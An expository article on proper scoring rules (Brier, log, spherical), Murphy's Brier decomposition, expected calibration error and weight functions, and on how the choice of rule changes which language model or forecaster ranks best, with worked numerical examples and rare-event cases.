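# How the choice of scoring rule changes which AI system looks best calibrated

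## Stated probabilities and the scores that grade them

An AI system states a probability when it gives a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, for how likely something is to be true. Language models (the systems behind chatbots) can do this on request. To compare models, researchers use a formula that turns each model's probabilities and the actual outcomes into a single score for how good the probabilities were. Several formulas are in common use, and they do not always rank the same model first.

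Sometimes the probability concerns a future event. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions such as whether the US government's March 2026 report would show consumer prices up at least 4.0% from a year earlier. The model saw only information available before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and then gave a probability. Once the outcome was known, the researchers recorded it as 1 for yes or 0 for no.

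A model can also state how likely its own answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-choice questions written by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues. Each model had to return a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certainty and 25 a blind guess. The arithmetic is the same as for a forecast, with p as the stated probability that the letter is correct and y as the outcome, which is 1 if the letter is correct and 0 if it is not.

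In both studies, the probability comes from the text the model writes. Researchers can instead read the internal probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, but companies often keep those hidden. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede, the written probability may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's habit of following instructions, rather than the model's internal uncertainty.

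### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number. Some formulas look sensible but reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability p gets p points if the event happens and 1 − p points if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. Saying 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.7 points. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn against this linear score for that reason in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard reference on the subject.

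A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Plain accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. It gives one point whenever the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, so a forecaster that believes 70% earns the same score by reporting 51%, 70% or 99%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (p − y)², averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a forecasting benchmark for AI agents, give a short proof that it is strictly proper. If the event happens with probability q, then

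expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term of the last line, which is zero only when p equals q. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Even someone who correctly puts an event at 0.8 should expect a score of 0.16.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

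log score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Higher is better, the best possible value is 0, and there is no worst value, since the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. (Many papers flip the sign and report log loss, where lower is better.)

The spherical score takes the probability given to what happened and divides it by the length of the forecast vector, meaning the pair (p, 1 − p) drawn as an arrow:

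spherical score = [yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)] / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

Dividing by the length gives every arrow a length of one, so its tip lies on a circle, or on a sphere when there are more than two outcomes. Only the arrow's direction then affects the score, and the expected score is highest when the arrow points the same way as the one for the true belief. Higher scores are again better, and the maximum is 1.

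A single yes/no forecast of 0.8 comes out as follows.

| Score | Event happens | Event does not happen | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | lower |
| Log | ln 0.8 = −0.223 | ln 0.2 = −1.609 | higher |
| Spherical | 0.8 / √0.68 = 0.970 | 0.2 / √0.68 = 0.243 | higher |

Suppose the forecaster believes 0.8 but says 0.9. The expected score gets worse under all three rules. The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.17, the log score falls from −0.500 to −0.545, and the spherical score falls from 0.825 to 0.817. But the size of the penalty for stating the wrong probability differs from rule to rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper rules will therefore rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

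Properness concerns incentives and assumes a forecaster that tries to score well. A language model answering a prompt may not be doing that unless its developers trained it on a score. The algebra is still useful for testing such a model if q is read as the real chance of the event instead of a private belief. The term (p − q)² then measures how far the stated probability was from the real one, however it was produced.

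Published scores also use different scales. Brier's original score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". This doubles the yes/no version used today, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a forecast of 0.8 that comes true scores 0.08. The "quadratic score" in Bickel (2007), *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, runs from −1 to 1, with higher values better; subtracting it from 1 gives Brier's original score. These differences don't change which forecaster does better, but the same forecasts may have a Brier score of 0.19 in one paper and 0.095 in another.

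Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would stop forecasters from "playing the system". The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts, which makes it possible to explain why one forecaster scored better than another.

### Calibration, resolution and Murphy's split

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

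In an invented set of 20 yes/no questions, 8 resolve yes, so the share that resolve yes, called the base rate, is 0.4. One forecaster uses only three different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Questions | Resolved yes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

Events given a probability of 0.1 happened 20% of the time, and events given 0.9 happened 80% of the time. The forecaster can clearly distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, but the stated probabilities are too extreme.

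Murphy's formula puts a figure on each of these facts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Write N for the number of questions and ō for the base rate. For each stated value pₖ, let nₖ be the number of times the forecaster used it and oₖ the frequency with which those events happened. Then

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)².

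Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is largest when half of them resolve yes. Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so zero is perfect and higher values are worse. Resolution is subtracted, so a higher value lowers (improves) the score.

For the 20 forecasts, uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each of the three stated values differs from its observed frequency by 0.1, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution is ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² + ¼ × (0.4 − 0.4)² + ¼ × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.02 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.06. The Brier score is therefore 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.06 = 0.19. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since twelve forecasts were off by 0.1, five by 0.5 and three by 0.9, and the average of the squares is 3.8/20 = 0.19.

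Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same parts, which is to score the forecasts three times: as issued, after replacing each stated value with the frequency observed for it, and after replacing every forecast with the base rate. Here the three Brier scores are 0.19, 0.18 and 0.24. Reliability is the improvement from the first replacement (0.19 − 0.18 = 0.01), resolution is how much better those corrected forecasts score than the base rate (0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06), and uncertainty is the base rate's score (0.24).

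The same recipe works for scores that don't use squared errors. With log loss, the 20 forecasts have an uncertainty of 0.673, a reliability of 0.038 and a resolution of 0.129, for a total of 0.582. Siegert credits Jochen Bröcker with the general result, from 2009, that every proper score splits in this way. The log and spherical scores therefore mix calibration and resolution, as the Brier score does.

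Real forecasts don't fall neatly on three values. A model may output 0.62, 0.635 and 0.07 only once each, which is too few to give a meaningful observed frequency for any of them. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins and treat each bin as one value. The parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because forecasts inside a bin differ from the bin's average. Siegert shows that taking differences between scores, as in the three-step recipe, restores the exact sum. Shrinking the bins instead would not work, because with one forecast per bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, the "corrected" forecasts look perfect, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error.

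### Expected calibration error

Many AI papers report a different figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the forecasts into ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. In each bin, take the gap between the average stated probability p̄ₖ and the observed frequency oₖ, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, counting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |p̄ₖ − oₖ|, for k = 1 to 10.

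The result can change with the number of bins, which the evaluator chooses. This measure is Murphy's reliability term alone, except that it uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. It has no equivalent of his resolution term.

In the example, the three stated values fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. Suppose a second forecaster knows that 40% of the events will happen but not which ones, and answers 0.4 every time. All 20 forecasts fall into one bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.4.

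| Measure | Forecaster with three values | Always 0.4 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.24 | three values |
| Log score | −0.582 | −0.673 | three values |
| Spherical score | 0.790 | 0.721 | three values |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | always 0.4 |

The forecaster who cannot tell one question from another is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster with useful knowledge has a worse ECE but a better result on every proper score, because 0.06 of resolution outweighs 0.01 of miscalibration. The forecaster with the best score is therefore not the best calibrated. The same happened with real models in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, where one model had the lowest Brier score and another had the lowest ECE.

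Meteorologists have known from the start that good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, better than the 0.42 that stating the base rate of 0.3 every day would have scored. He warned that usefulness also depended on how often the forecaster gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery later wrote that base-rate forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning they stay vague. In practice, a constant forecaster has to estimate the base rate of future events from past records, and will show some calibration error if the estimate is off.

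The same trick works when a model rates its own answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model that gets 70% of a test right and states 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. But its confidence doesn't help find the 30% it got wrong. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence that models state before and after reasoning, therefore distinguishes "absolute calibration" from "failure prediction", which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

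Forecasters who predict the same events share the same uncertainty term, so it cancels when we compare their scores. On a question-answering test, each model predicts whether its own answer is right, so the base rate is the model's own accuracy and the uncertainty term can differ between models. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Neither has any resolution, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because their accuracies differ.

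This makes it risky to read a Brier score as a measure of calibration, as people often do. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that lower Brier values "indicate better calibration", and name Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated of their 15 models because it scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model at 82.7%, has the same score to three decimals. Their baseline, a blind guesser who says 25% on every four-choice question and is right a quarter of the time, scores 0.1875, far worse than Opus. But the guesser is perfectly calibrated in the long run, while Opus was underconfident in all four categories of question, so its calibration error cannot be zero. Opus's score means only that its answers and confidence levels, taken together, did much better than guessing.

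## Why proper scoring rules rank imperfect forecasters differently

If one forecaster knows the true chances and another doesn't, every strictly proper scoring rule ranks the first one higher in the long run. But properness alone doesn't determine how two forecasters rank when both are wrong, as they usually are on real questions. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one AI system says 98% while another says 81%. Properness implies only that both have worse expected scores than a system that says 90%.

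Which of two imperfect forecasters ranks first depends on the scoring rule, and the differences between rules follow a pattern. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared pairs of forecasts that were wrong by the same amount to find which one scores better under each rule. The idea came from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1971 that any grounds for choosing among scoring rules must come from how real forecasters depart from the ideal.

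### Errors of equal size

Let q be the true chance of an event, and let q be above one half. One forecaster is overconfident and says q + e. The other is underconfident and says q − e. The error e is smaller than 1 − q, so the higher forecast stays below 1. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.08, the two forecasts are 0.98 and 0.82. (For events with a chance below one half, everything below holds in mirror image.)

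Under the Brier score the two forecasters tie. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so both pay the same penalty, e².

Under the log score the underconfident forecaster does better. The expected log loss of a stated probability p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope as p changes is

(p − q) / [p(1 − p)].

Imagine both forecasters starting at the truth and moving outwards at the same speed. At distance e, the overconfident one's expected loss is growing at the rate e / [(q + e)(1 − q − e)], and the underconfident one's at the rate e / [(q − e)(1 − q + e)]. The product p(1 − p) is largest at one half and shrinks towards 1, so the overconfident forecaster has the smaller denominator and the faster-growing loss. Both started level, so the overconfident forecaster is behind at every distance. Machete gives the difference between the two rates, which in this notation is

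2e²(2q − 1) / {[q² − e²][(1 − q)² − e²]}.

This is positive whenever q is above one half. When q is exactly one half it is zero, and the forecasters tie.

Under the spherical score, the overconfident forecaster does better. The expected score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the stated arrow, (p, 1 − p), and the true one, (q, 1 − q). As a forecast moves away from the truth, the cosine falls at a rate proportional to e divided by the cube of the stated arrow's length. Arrows grow from a length of 0.707 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1, so the cosine falls more slowly on the confident side. The same result follows from geometry, because the tips of all the arrows lie on one straight line, and a step along that line turns a long arrow less than a short one. In the example, the true arrow is 5.2 degrees away from the arrow for 0.98 and 6.0 degrees away from the arrow for 0.82.

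Machete concludes that anyone who picks a scoring rule is "deciding preferred departures" from the truth. For example, water companies that underestimate the chance of a drought may run short, so a score for drought forecasts should penalize probabilities that are too low more heavily. The log score fits this case because drought is rare in the UK, which makes a low probability the confident forecast, and the log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Overstating the chance of extreme inflation can set off panic buying, so the spherical score fits better for inflation forecasts.

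These leanings hold for yes/no events but not for every forecast of a numerical quantity. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compares two forecasts of a quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Both have the right centre, but one states a standard deviation of σ, which is above 1, and the other states 1/σ. The wider forecast scores better under the log score, as the yes/no case would suggest, but it also scores better under the continuous version of the Brier score. The two tie under the spherical score.

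### Two examples with a true probability of 0.9

When two forecasts miss the true probability by different amounts, the closer one always has the better expected Brier score. Under the log and spherical scores, the closer forecast can still have the worse expected score if its error is only slightly smaller and lies on the side that the rule penalises more. The table gives the expected scores for an event with a true probability of 90%.

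| Stated probability | Size of error | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.0900 | −0.3251 | 0.9055 |
| 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.0964 | −0.4094 | 0.9019 |
| 0.985 | 0.085 | 0.0972 | −0.4336 | 0.9014 |
| 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.0964 | −0.3501 | 0.9005 |
| 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0981 | −0.3557 | 0.8991 |

An overconfident forecast of 0.98 is slightly closer to the true probability than a forecast of 0.81, so it has the better Brier score. It also has the better spherical score. Under the log score, the 0.81 forecast does much better.

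In the second pair, 0.985 and 0.82, the underconfident forecast is slightly closer. It has the better Brier and log scores, but the spherical score ranks 0.985 higher. Together, the two pairs show that either the log score or the spherical score can rank forecasts differently from the other two scores.

Machete proves that under the log score, any underconfident error ties with some smaller overconfident error. When the true probability is 0.9, a forecast of 0.81 ties with one of about 0.958. Overconfident forecasts below 0.958 beat 0.81 under both the log and Brier scores, while those between 0.958 and 0.99 beat it under Brier but lose to it under log. The spherical score penalizes overconfidence so lightly here that even a forecast of 1.0 beats 0.81, by 0.9000 to 0.8991, although a forecast of 1.0 has an infinitely bad expected log score.

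### One question and many

Strictly proper scoring rules always agree on which of two forecasters did better on a single yes/no question. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster who gave it the higher probability scores better under every such rule. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) includes a proof of this, which goes back to the statistician Mark Schervish in 1989. For example, a forecast of 0.98 scores better than 0.81 under the Brier, log and spherical rules if the event happens, and worse under all three if it doesn't.

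The size of the win differs. If the two forecasters give these same numbers on many questions, the one who says 0.98 gains a little on each yes and loses a lot on each no.

| Rule | Lead of 0.98 after a yes | Lead of 0.81 after a no | Yeses needed to offset one no | Share of yeses at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.026 | 0.208 | 7.9 | 88.8% |
| Brier | 0.036 | 0.304 | 8.5 | 89.5% |
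| Log | 0.191 | 2.251 | 11.8 | 92.2% |

If nine questions in ten resolve yes, a forecast of 0.98 has the better average under the spherical and Brier scores but the worse average under the log score. Under all three rules, 0.98 scores better on the nine questions that resolve yes. The rankings differ only because the average depends on how large the loss on the tenth question is compared with the nine gains, and that ratio varies by rule.

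With three or more options the rules can disagree on one question. The log score depends only on the probability given to the option that turned out right. Bickel credits Shuford and colleagues with the proof, from 1966, that it is the only proper rule with this property, which statisticians call locality. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over the wrong options. Both reward an even spread. (With two options there is nothing to spread, since the wrong one must get whatever is left.)

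In Bickel's example with four options, a forecaster who puts 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on one wrong answer gets about the same Brier score as one who puts 0.51 on the right answer and splits the rest equally among the three wrong ones. Small changes to the second forecast produce every kind of disagreement between scoring rules about which forecast is better. The Brier scores in the table below are sums of the squared errors over all four options.

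| Probabilities, right answer first | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | Spherical (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.320 | −0.511 | 0.832 |
| 0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.307 | −0.654 | 0.883 |
| 0.50, then 0.167 on each of the others | 0.333 | −0.693 | 0.866 |

The forecast of 0.60 scores better than 0.52 under the log score but worse under the Brier and spherical scores. It scores better than 0.50 under the log and Brier scores but worse under the spherical score.

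This matters when testing language models on multiple-choice questions. If the models give a probability for every option, two scoring rules can rank them differently on a single question. If they give only one answer and one confidence figure, the rankings can differ only after the scores are averaged across questions, as with yes/no forecasts.

### Weight functions

For yes/no events, one formula covers all the proper rules and accounts for the results so far. Schervish's 1989 theorem shows that, apart from technical conditions, every proper scoring rule corresponds to a weight function w(t), which is never negative and fixes how heavily the rule counts errors near each probability t. If the true chance is q, then stating p instead of q costs

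extra expected loss = ∫ (t − q) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The integral runs from the true probability q to the stated probability p, adding up the distance of each point t from q multiplied by the weight at t. When p is below q, the integral runs backwards and t − q is negative, so the two signs cancel and the penalty is still positive. With a constant weight of 2, the integral equals (p − q)², the Brier penalty.

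*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) lists the weights of the common rules. The Brier score has the same weight at every t. The log score has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. The paper doesn't list the spherical score, but its equations give a weight of 1/(t² + (1 − t)²)^(3/2), which is highest at t = 0.5. Multiplying a rule's weight function by a constant doesn't change how the rule ranks forecasters, so the table scales each rule's weight to equal 1 at t = 0.5.

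| Rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 1 | 1.19 | 2.78 | 25.3 |
| Spherical | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Machete's results for equal errors follow from the rows. Suppose q = 0.9, and the overconfident forecaster gives a probability closer to 1 while the underconfident one gives a probability closer to 0.5 by the same amount. The log score penalises overconfidence more because its weight increases as the forecast approaches 1. The spherical score penalises it less because its weight decreases, and the Brier score penalises both errors equally because its weight is constant.

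The formula also shows that switching between proper rules cannot reverse the order of two forecasts that err on the same side of the true probability. The gap between the true probability and the farther forecast includes the nearer forecast's entire gap, so the nearer forecast never scores worse in expectation under any proper rule, as Buja and colleagues note. This is why 0.98 beats 0.985 and 0.82 beats 0.81 in every column of the table of expected scores.

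When the forecasts lie on opposite sides of the truth, the paths don't overlap, and the weights determine which forecast scores better. Setting the two penalties equal and solving for q shows that the forecasts tie when the true chance q equals the average of all the probabilities between them, weighted by w. For the Brier score that average is the midpoint, so 0.81 and 0.98 tie at 0.895. The log score gives extra weight to probabilities near 1, which raises the tie point to 0.922.

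Other rules give other tie points. Buja and colleagues proposed a flexible set of rules, the beta family, with weight function

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1),

where α and β are numbers above −1 that the evaluator chooses. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score and setting both to 0 gives the log score. With both at −½, the result is the rule implicit in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers. It has even more weight at the extremes than the log score. As α and β grow together, the weight piles up at one half, and the rule approaches plain accuracy.

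| Rule | True chance at which 0.81 and 0.98 tie | Better forecast if the true chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss (α = β = −½) | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| Log (α = β = 0) | 0.922 | 0.81 |
| Brier (α = β = 1) | 0.895 | 0.98 |
| Spherical (outside the family) | 0.888 | 0.98 |
| α = β = 2 | 0.874 | 0.98 |
| α = 1, β = 3 | 0.857 | 0.98 |

An evaluator can choose a weight function concentrated near 0.81 or near 0.98, so the true chance at which the two forecasts tie can fall anywhere between them. For any true chance between those two numbers, some strictly proper rule ranks 0.81 first and another ranks 0.98 first.

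When α and β differ, the rule treats high and low probabilities differently, and when both are positive, its weight centres on α/(α + β). Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, warn that such a rule can be technically strictly proper but hardly so in practice. With α = 30 and β = 90, nearly all the weight is around 0.25, so a forecaster who always says 0.85 gets practically the same score as one who always says 0.5. The spherical score belongs to a separate family, the pseudospherical rules, which also has the log score as a limiting case.

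Real test sets mix questions with different true chances, so the ranking can reverse even when both systems err in the same direction. Suppose half the questions have a true chance of 0.5 and half have 0.95, and two systems are each overconfident on a different half. System A forecasts 0.6 on the first half and the true chance on the second. System B forecasts the true chance on the first half and 0.99 on the second. The extra expected loss for each system on the half it gets wrong is as follows.

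| Rule | A: says 0.6, truth 0.5 | B: says 0.99, truth 0.95 | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0100 | 0.0016 | B |
| Log | 0.0204 | 0.0413 | A |
| Spherical | 0.0137 | 0.0009 | B |

The spherical score has most of its weight in the middle of the scale, where A's error is, while the log score has most of its weight near the end, where B's error is. An evaluator using only the log score would rank A above B, even though B's error is less than half the size of A's in percentage points.

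### When no reversal is possible

The weights also have a practical meaning that lets us say exactly when all proper rules agree. A person might act on a forecast only if the stated probability is above some threshold t. Acting when nothing happens is a false alarm, with a loss of t, and failing to act when the event happens is a miss, with a loss of 1 − t. Acting is then the right choice exactly when the true chance is above t. A low threshold suits someone for whom misses are much worse than false alarms. Buja and colleagues show that every proper score is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, where w(t) is the weight on the person whose threshold is t.

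In the running example, the forecast of 0.81 misleads people with thresholds between 0.81 and 0.9 into not acting when they should. The forecast of 0.98 leads people with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.98 to act when they shouldn't. Everybody else makes the right choice with either forecast. The ranking depends on which misled group the scoring rule weights more heavily.

If one forecaster's average loss is no higher than another's at every threshold, and lower at some, it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule, however the rule weights the thresholds. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call this dominance. They propose checking for it with a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. If the curves cross, neither forecaster dominates, and an evaluator can reverse the ranking by shifting enough weight to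 one side of the crossing.

The 20 invented forecasts from the previous section make a good test because the Brier, log and spherical scores all rank the forecaster who used three values above the one who always said 0.4. The next table gives the total cost over the 20 questions at four thresholds. It also includes a corrected version of the three-value forecaster, with each stated value replaced by its observed frequency.

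| Threshold | Stated 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Corrected to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | Always 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.30 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.60 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.85 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The original forecasts are better than "always 0.4" for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. They are worse between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9, where their exaggerated values lead people to the wrong choice. So although the three popular scores all favor the original forecasts, other proper rules can favor "always 0.4". For example, a beta-family rule with α = 15 and β = 85, which puts most of its weight near 0.15, ranks "always 0.4" above the original forecasts. The corrected forecasts are at least as good as "always 0.4" at every threshold, so no proper rule can rank them below it.

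The corrected forecaster is an instance of a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert, from 2014, which Ehm and colleagues cite. If two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one comes out ahead under every proper rule. Both conditions matter. A system with more information can lose its lead by misusing it, as the original three-value forecaster did. And two perfectly calibrated systems can still change places if each knows something the other doesn't. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as often as their ROC curves do. (An ROC curve plots the share of events caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold varies, and measures only how well a forecaster separates events from non-events.)

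Dominance is uncommon outside such ideal cases. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019), a paper on financial risk forecasts, calls it a "rare situation". *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), also on financial risk, notes that the plots can be inconclusive, with neither forecaster dominating. Even when one forecaster dominates, the order of the others can depend on the rule. In a simulation in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the forecaster that made the best use of the available information came first under every strictly proper rule, but the order of the other three, whose forecasts were distorted or noisy, varied. One of them, Jitter, moved ahead of the other two, Under and Over, when the rule concentrated on thresholds around 20%.

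Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same mixture in real forecasts of solar flares, made a day ahead by four institutions in 2016 and 2017. The forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dominated those from the Korean Space Weather Agency, so they rank higher under any proper rule. The American forecasts were also better than the Belgian ones, which came second on both Brier and log scores, at nearly every threshold but not all. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. Under the log score, the Dublin forecasts ranked higher because the Korean agency had at least once given a probability of zero to an outcome that occurred.

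## Rare events and confident mistakes

The Korean agency's zero was an extreme case, but even without zeros, the scoring rules disagree most about events that almost never happen. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a model that predicts 0.01% and one that predicts 2% are both off by about one percentage point, but the first forecast is a hundredth of the true chance and the second is only double it. The table shows how much each model's expected loss exceeds that of a 1% forecast.

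| Rule | Says 0.01% | Says 2% | First loss divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000098 | 0.000100 | 0.98 |
| Spherical | 0.000050 | 0.000053 | 0.94 |
| Log | 0.0362 | 0.0031 | 11.6 |

The Brier and spherical scores put the 0.01% model slightly ahead. Under the log score, its excess loss is about twelve times the other's.

Suppose the models answer 1,000 such questions and ten of the events happen. Under the Brier score, the 2% model gains a total of 0.394 points over the other model on those ten questions and loses 0.396 on the remaining 990, so the two nearly cancel. Under log loss, it gains 53.0 on the ten and loses only 19.9 on the rest.

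A short formula shows what each rule responds to. Let q be the true chance and r the stated probability divided by q. When both probabilities are small,

extra log loss ≈ q(r − 1 − ln r)

extra Brier loss = q²(r − 1)².

If an event becomes a hundred times rarer and the forecaster is still wrong by the same factor, the log penalty shrinks a hundredfold and the Brier penalty ten-thousandfold. Rare events therefore barely affect a Brier average. Saying 0% for every 1% event adds 0.0001 per question to the Brier penalty, as much as saying 51% for a fair coin. The log score penalizes even the milder mistake of saying 0.01% for the 1% events about 180 times as heavily as the mistake about the coin.

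Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives an example in which an event has a one in ten chance and the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above a forecast of one in four. He calls the zero forecast "a disaster" and concludes that nobody can trust the score to pick the better of two forecasts. That goes too far if the forecasts serve people whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. But the complaint is fair for people who have to act on small chances, such as flood planners.

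When errors are compared as ratios, though, the log score does not penalize low forecasts especially heavily. For a 1% event, a forecast ten times too low (0.1%) has an excess log loss of 0.014, while one ten times too high (10%) has an excess of 0.071. Whether underestimates should be penalized more is an open question for people who estimate how often AI systems fail. Underestimates are a concern because, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, people use language models on such a scale that events nobody saw during development are likely to occur once a model is in use.

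Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating the chance that a small language model's top choice for the next piece of text is one particular token (a word or part of a word). The true chances ran from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. To grade the estimates they used a family of proper rules with weight function

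w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

where ε is a tiny constant and α sets how fast the weight grows towards zero. Leaving ε aside, α = 0 gives squared error, and α = 2 gives a measure called the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 an estimate ten times too high costs as much as one ten times too low. Above 1.5 the low estimate costs more, and below it the high one does. (Near zero the log score behaves like α = 1, which fits the tenfold example.)

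The ranking of the methods depended on this choice. Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, searches the model's internal states in stages. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the strongest older method, QLD, in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. QLD tends to overestimate, which protected it when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, and it could then outperform GA-AMLS.

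### Zeros and probability floors

A forecast of exactly zero gets the best possible score if the event doesn't happen. If the event does happen, the Brier loss is 1, the spherical score is 0, and the log loss is infinite. One such forecast makes the average log loss infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Rounding alone can cause this, since a model that writes whole percentages will turn 0.4% into 0%.

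Benchmarks usually prevent infinite log penalties with a probability floor, which raises any lower forecast to a set minimum. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which replays resolved prediction-market questions alongside dated news, used a floor of 0.001. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities without writing text, used 0.0001. When an event given zero probability happens, the penalty is −ln 0.001 = 6.91 under the first floor and −ln 0.0001 = 9.21 under the second. Over 1,000 questions, one such miss adds 0.0069 or 0.0092 to the average penalty.

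That difference can decide a ranking. Suppose three of 1,000 questions resolve yes, one model always says 0% and another always says 1%.

| Score (lower is better) | Always 0% | Always 1% | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, floor 0.001 | 0.0207 | 0.0238 | always 0% |
| Log loss, floor 0.0001 | 0.0276 | 0.0238 | always 1% |
| Log loss, no floor | infinite | 0.0238 | always 1% |
| Brier | 0.00300 | 0.00304 | always 0% |

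The forecasts and outcomes are the same in every row. The two models would tie at a floor of about 0.00035.

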